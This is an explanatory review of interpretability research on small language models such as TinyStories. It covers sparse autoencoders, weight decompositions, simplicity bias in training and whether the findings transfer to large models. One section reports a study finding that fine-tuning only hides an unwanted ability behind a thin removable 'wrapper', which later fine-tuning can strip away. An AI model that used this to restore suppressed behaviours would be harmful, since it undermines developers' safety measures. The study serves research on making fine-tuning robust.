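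Nabeshima trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features each, then searched both for the closest match to the small SAE's female-words feature. The Matryoshka SAE's closest match had activations that correlated with the original feature's at 0.98, while the standard SAE's fired only on variants of "she". Matryoshka SAEs also preserved the features of small SAEs better on average at most places in the model, but they reconstructed the activations only about as well as a standard SAE 0.4 times their size.

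This comparison can't be checked against a known set of correct features. It assumes that the features found by small SAEs are the ones worth preserving, which is plausible for "female words" but doesn't show that the model uses those features. On the Sparse Transformer, where the neurons are known, the Matryoshka SAE matched them less well than the ordinary one did (0.365 against 0.464). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because many of those neurons are narrow and the Matryoshka method was meant to protect broad concepts. But fixing the holes doesn't guarantee a closer match to the model's own units.

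Researchers can also split up a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) looked for directions in the weights that strongly affect only some predictions. They divided one attention block of the 8-million-parameter TinyStories model into 100 such subnetworks. They found most of the subnetworks interpretable, including one that completes "Thank" with "you", but the reconstruction error was 40%.

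### Simple patterns come first

TinyStories models also need so little compute that researchers can study them throughout training. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model learns simple patterns in text before complex ones. They ranked patterns by how many tokens interact. A two-way interaction links two tokens, such as "once" and "upon". In a three-way interaction, the effect of one word depends on another, as when "not" changes what "happy" implies about the next word.

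Counting such patterns directly is impractical for more than a few tokens, so the researchers built a simplified transformer that, with *n* layers, can represent interactions only up to order 2^(*n*−1) + 1. They trained versions with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, giving limits of 3, 9 and 33, and used each one to rewrite 620 stories by replacing tokens one at a time. These "clones" keep only the simpler patterns of the original. The two-layer clone has the right vocabulary but poor grammar. One of its sentences begins "He was very hungry lion the with not could play".

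Rende and colleagues then trained a standard four-layer BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on the real stories and tested it on the clones during training. Its loss was similar on all the clones for about the first 6,000 steps. It hardly improved on the three-way clone after 10,000 steps and stopped improving on the nine-way clone after about 30,000, but it was still improving on the 33-way clone at 100,000. A two-layer model that predicts the next token, of a design Eldan and Li had used, learned the patterns in the same order but in fewer steps, levelling off on the simplest ones within 500.

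Nguyen also found a progression of this kind when comparing a TinyStories model with n-gram rules. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) suggests one theoretical reason, based on an analysis of transformers without MLP blocks that start from very small weights. The output weights at first grow in proportion to *t*, the number of training steps times the learning rate, and reflect which token tends to follow which. The value weights, which carry information about the wider context, grow as *t*², and the weights that determine where the model attends grow as *t*⁴, so word pairs dominate while *t* is small.

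However, simplicity may not be the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training, raises the possibility that models learn frequent patterns first and that frequent patterns tend to be simple. TinyStories is a poor corpus for separating the effects of frequency and simplicity because so many of its stories share the same short phrases.

A study on SimpleStories adds model size to the picture. Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, trained models of several sizes, passing over the data once. At each stage they asked whether a model was improving through strong patterns, where a small change to the parameters shifts many predictions together, or through weak ones. Their measure is

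χ = Σ γ_k² p_k

where *p_k* is pattern *k*'s share of the model's total sensitivity to its parameters, and *γ_k*² is the share of the current error signal that lies along that pattern. A value near 1 means that the model is learning from its strongest patterns, and a value near 0 that it is learning from weak ones.

The value fell during training in every model, and fell further in larger models. The same happened in models that predict the next pixel of an image. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that larger models reach a lower loss because they can keep learning from signals too weak for smaller ones to use. The data fit that explanation but don't prove it. The strength of a signal here refers to the model's response to training, not the number of words involved, so the result parallels Rende's but doesn't replicate it.

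### Does fine-tuning remove an ability?

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller dataset, to stop it from producing unwanted text. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023) tested whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. Most of their experiments used artificial tasks such as counting letters. For a more realistic test, they trained models with 91 million parameters on TinyStories-Instruct, which labels stories that contain a plot twist, and then tried to stop the models from writing twists by fine-tuning them.

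Jain and colleagues tried three methods of removing a model's ability to write stories with twists. The first was to fine-tune it on stories without twists. The second also added the instruction "Twist" to some of those stories, so that the model learned to ignore it. The third replaced the instruction for foreshadowing with "Twist". They then fine-tuned each model again, only on stories with twists, to see how fast the ability returned. As a control, they gave the same training to a model that had never been trained on stories with twists. They used a GPT-3.5 classifier with 92% accuracy to judge the stories.

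Fine-tuning on stories without twists barely worked, leaving twists in 44% or 69% of stories depending on the learning rate. The second method gives the fairest comparison because it brought the figure down to 12%, the same as for the control:

| Steps of retraining on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second method, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second method, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
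| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned twists much faster than the control learned them, which suggests that they still had much of the ability. But the percentages are rough. Nearly all the figures in the study are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

Other measurements support the conclusion. During retraining, the fine-tuned models reached a lower loss on stories with twists than the control did. Jain and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a story contained a twist. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate hardly reduced the probes' accuracy, and fine-tuning at the higher rate reduced it somewhat more. A model presumably needs to be able to recognise a twist in order to write one, though the two abilities are different.

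In the letter-counting experiments, the researchers could sometimes restore the original ability by deleting just 5 to 15 neurons. They describe fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around an ability that remains intact, and warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for something else. They did not look for the neurons that suppress twists in the TinyStories models, so there is evidence that the ability to write twists survives in those models, but not that a wrapper hides it.

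## Do the findings hold for large models?

Few people need to know how a five-layer network completes a simple story, so most researchers who study TinyStories models hope to learn something that also applies to large ones.

A method, such as using transcoders in place of SAEs, may carry over to large models. A general phenomenon, such as learning simple patterns before complex ones, may too. Expecting to find a particular circuit in another model, such as the 11 neurons that predict "eat", is a much more specific claim. These claims need different evidence, and a method can be useful on a large model even if none of the small model's circuits exist there.

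### Are these models just collections of word patterns?

Researchers disagree about whether a complete explanation of a TinyStories model would help explain a model like GPT-4. Sceptics suspect that simple rules about which words follow which, plus a lot of memorisation, could predict these stories almost as well as the models do. The explanation would then be a long list of such rules, with nothing about reasoning. One argument for this view is that a one-layer model was supposedly among the best in the original paper, and a single layer can do little step-by-step computation.

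The scores don't support that argument. On consistency, the one-layer model scored about two points lower than the eight-layer model of the same width. On instruction-following, it scored 5.81, while Eldan and Li's 12-layer model of width 128 scored 6.94 with a third as many parameters in its layers. The one-layer model also has an MLP block, so it isn't just a table of word pairs and triples.

Nguyen's n-gram study is a more direct test. Each of its rules takes up to seven recent tokens, keeps some, ignores some and replaces some with a wildcard, then predicts whatever most often followed that pattern in the training text. For example, one rule treats "the tired dog" as "the", any word, then "dog". The 79% agreement on TinyStories comes from choosing a rule separately for each prediction from a set of 378. Nguyen also tested a single fixed rule, which finds the longest run of up to seven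 recent tokens that occurs in the training text and predicts what usually came next.

| | TinyStories (160M parameters) | Wikipedia (1.4B parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting rule matches the model's top choice | 79% | 68% |
| Fixed rule matches the model's top choice | 57% | 44% |
| Model's top choice is the actual next token | 70% | 55% |

The fixed rule is the fairer test of the sceptical view because it makes its predictions without using the model. Its predictions differ from the TinyStories model's more than 40% of the time.

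Even the best-fitting rules only loosely reproduce the model's probabilities. Nguyen measured the distance between a rule's prediction and the model's as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the best-fitting rules, the average distance was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia.

Nguyen's other tests suggest that the rules fit the Wikipedia model less well mainly because of the text, although that model is also almost nine times as large. With 160-million-parameter models on both corpora, and a slightly different way of choosing the best rule, agreement was 78% on TinyStories and 64% on Wikipedia. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, the figures were 78% and 65%.

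Others argue that large models may also be collections of heuristics, and that fully understanding even a small one would be a real advance. Nguyen's figures partly support this view, since the larger models predicted text better without becoming less rule-like. But 1.4 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Nguyen thinks the best models clearly go well beyond n-gram rules. Writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for instance, takes more than associations between literal words. Nguyen speculates that a large model might apply similar rules to categories of words, but leaves finding such rules to future work.

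A complete explanation of a TinyStories model might well be a very long list and might reveal little about GPT-4. It would still be useful, because it would show that current methods can completely explain a fluent model.

### What is missing at this scale?

Small models lack some of what researchers most want to explain in large ones. Korznikov and colleagues write that the Sparse Transformer cannot represent features for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. Its neurons respond to surface patterns of grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. It also processes at most 256 tokens at a time, roughly the length of one story.

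They propose training a larger Sparse Transformer and expect the required computation to be manageable. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, already widen their MLP blocks 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation.

Size alone wouldn't be enough, though, because the stories contain very little world knowledge for a larger model to learn. The formula relating loss to sparsity comes from models that differ only in the number of neurons and the limit on how many can be active, so applying it to a deeper or wider network is a guess.

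Dead neurons, which almost never fire, are another obstacle. They make up 3.5% of the neurons in the main model but 22.9% in the version with twice as many neurons and the same limit of eight active ones, even though training reset inactive neurons every 1,000 steps.

OpenAI researchers have reported difficulty scaling a related design. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues set most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This produced compact circuits that people could understand, but keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge.

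### Phenomena carry over better than circuits

A phenomenon is more likely to hold for large models if it already holds across several model sizes or corpora. Nikolaou and colleagues' result on SimpleStories is promising because the trend they found grew stronger with model size. The finding that fine-tuned TinyStories models quickly relearn plot twists has less support of this kind, because the models were all the same size.

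Nguyen compared five models trained on the same stories in different orders. Where their next-token predictions were very similar, a simple n-gram rule usually described those predictions well, even if the preceding words were rare in the training text. The pattern was nearly identical when Nguyen repeated the test on Wikipedia.

Another of Nguyen's findings has yet to be tested in this way. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten passes, until it was memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting new stories. Nguyen then measured the model's loss on training text when it could use only the last few tokens. That loss eventually rose, as did the loss on new stories. Developers might therefore be able to use it to tell when to stop training, without setting text aside for validation. The Wikipedia models were trained for only one pass, so those experiments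 could not test this.

The best evidence on circuits comes from models trained on broader text than TinyStories. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for several tasks in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same overall algorithm and types of components could reappear in models of different sizes. However, the individual attention heads involved could change during training, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

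This makes it reasonable to look for a similar algorithm in a larger model, but not for the same parts. For the "eat" circuit, no one has tested whether even a second model of the same size would solve the problem in the same way, because the Sparse Transformers share a random seed.

### Do methods still work on large models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest case of a method moving from tiny models to large ones. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied them to a one-layer transformer that was similar in size to the TinyStories models, though not trained on TinyStories. Within a year, OpenAI had trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

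A method can run on a large model and still give poor results. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, how much worse a model performs when an SAE's output replaces its real activations. The model typically predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE. These figures are rough extrapolations from scaling curves, and they describe the SAEs of that time.

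Researchers often report "loss recovered" instead, which makes the damage look smaller because it compares the SAE with deleting the activations altogether. One reply to Bushnaq gives an example in which the original loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 3, and deletion raises it to 13. The SAE recovers about 90% of the loss, even though an increase from 2 to 3 means the model performs severely worse.

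The same problem affects TinyStories results. The SAE that Anders studied recovered 78% of the loss by this measure, but it still raised the loss by about 25%. Reducing the width of Eldan and Li's 12-layer model from 128 to 64 raises its loss by as much. The narrower model has a quarter as many parameters in its layers and writes much less consistent stories.

A given score also means different things at different model sizes. As another comment in the thread points out, a large model that lost 95% of its circuits might still predict most common words correctly, while a small one might not. Good reconstruction on a TinyStories model is therefore a poor guide to what an SAE would miss in a large one.

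Rankings of methods may carry over better than scores. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on larger models and found transcoder features easier to interpret. The Sparse Transformer later gave the same ranking on a different measure, so the tiny-model result supported an earlier finding from larger models.

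There is still reason for caution about any method that does well on the Sparse Transformer, because that model's design guarantees that each MLP block's output is a sum of features from one dictionary, which is the assumption behind SAEs. Bushnaq doubts that ordinary models work this way.

Suppose a model represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits respond to "elephant", for instance to recall facts about elephants. Others respond to "size", which also applies to houses. Either a sum of animals or a sum of attributes can describe the activations, but adding the two would count everything twice. A dictionary of animals makes the size circuit appear to have a thousand connections, and a dictionary of attributes similarly complicates the elephant circuit.

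One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units in this example, because the model can't represent an elephant separately from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that some circuits still depend on the elephant direction itself, and that describing those circuits through attributes would hide this dependence. Bushnaq expects such cases to be common but calls this a "current dumb guess". If the guess is right, a method could recover the Sparse Transformer's features very accurately and still struggle with a large model.

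Bushnaq's suggestion is to start from the weights, by splitting them into simple circuits and then seeing which directions those circuits use.

### Small models trained on broader text

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the weights-first approach to a 67-million-parameter model trained on the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Bushnaq is one of the paper's lead authors.

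The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece *c* responds to one direction in its input, *v_c*, and writes one direction to its output, *u_c*. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training favours a set of pieces in which only a few are needed for any given input.

The pieces that aren't needed should be removable in any combination without changing the model's output. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations. The new version searches for the combinations that change the output most, so a decomposition that misrepresents how the model works is less likely to pass.

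The Goodfire team found the pieces about as interpretable as transcoder features, and less prone to splitting one feature into several narrower ones. Some pieces explained attention behaviour spread over several heads. For example, two pieces in one attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The team also traced how the model predicts "his" or "her" and closes brackets, and used the pieces to manually edit its predictions about emotions.

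Earlier versions of this method had worked on toy models and on a single layer of GPT-2 small, but not on a whole language model. A 67-million-parameter model is far smaller than the ones people use, so the result is a step towards large models but doesn't show that the method works on them.

Training a small model on broader text lets researchers study behaviour that children's stories rarely require. It probably also makes the model less fluent, since even GPT-2 small, with nearly twice as many parameters, struggled to stay coherent. A TinyStories model is therefore better for studying how a model keeps track of a plot, while a small model trained on the Pile is better for studying brackets or varied grammar. Neither is well suited to studying abstract reasoning.

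### Should researchers drop a method that fails on a tiny model?

Testing a method on a TinyStories model first can save a lot of computing time. If the method fails there, abandoning it is reasonable only if the small model was a fair test of it.

Some interpretability research can't be done on TinyStories models. Researchers looking for features that represent world knowledge will find few, because these models have almost no such knowledge. Methods that rely on a model describing its own activations need a model that can answer questions, and a TinyStories model can only write stories.

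In other cases the test measures the wrong thing. For example, the Matryoshka SAE's low score on the Sparse Transformer is weak evidence about whether the method preserves a broad concept like "female words" in a larger model.

The ordinary SAE's failure is harder to discount because Korznikov and colleagues tested it on a block that fits its assumptions. It is unlikely to be more reliable on blocks that don't fit them. Even so, the test covers only one block's output. The result gives good reason to doubt that SAE features are the model's own units, but an SAE could still help find passages on a topic.

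A failure may also mean that the problem is hard at any size. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes the hope of reading a network like a computer program, and names polysemantic neurons as one of the main obstacles. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center published a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that remain uninterpreted. These models are thousands of times smaller than most TinyStories models. A method that can't fully explain them is unlikely to fully explain a larger model, though it may still answer narrower questions.

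Early results can also be poor because a method is immature. When Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey tried to decompose a TinyStories attention block in 2025, the reconstruction error was large. The following year, a Goodfire team that included Bushnaq and Sharkey decomposed a whole language model using a different method based on the same broad idea.
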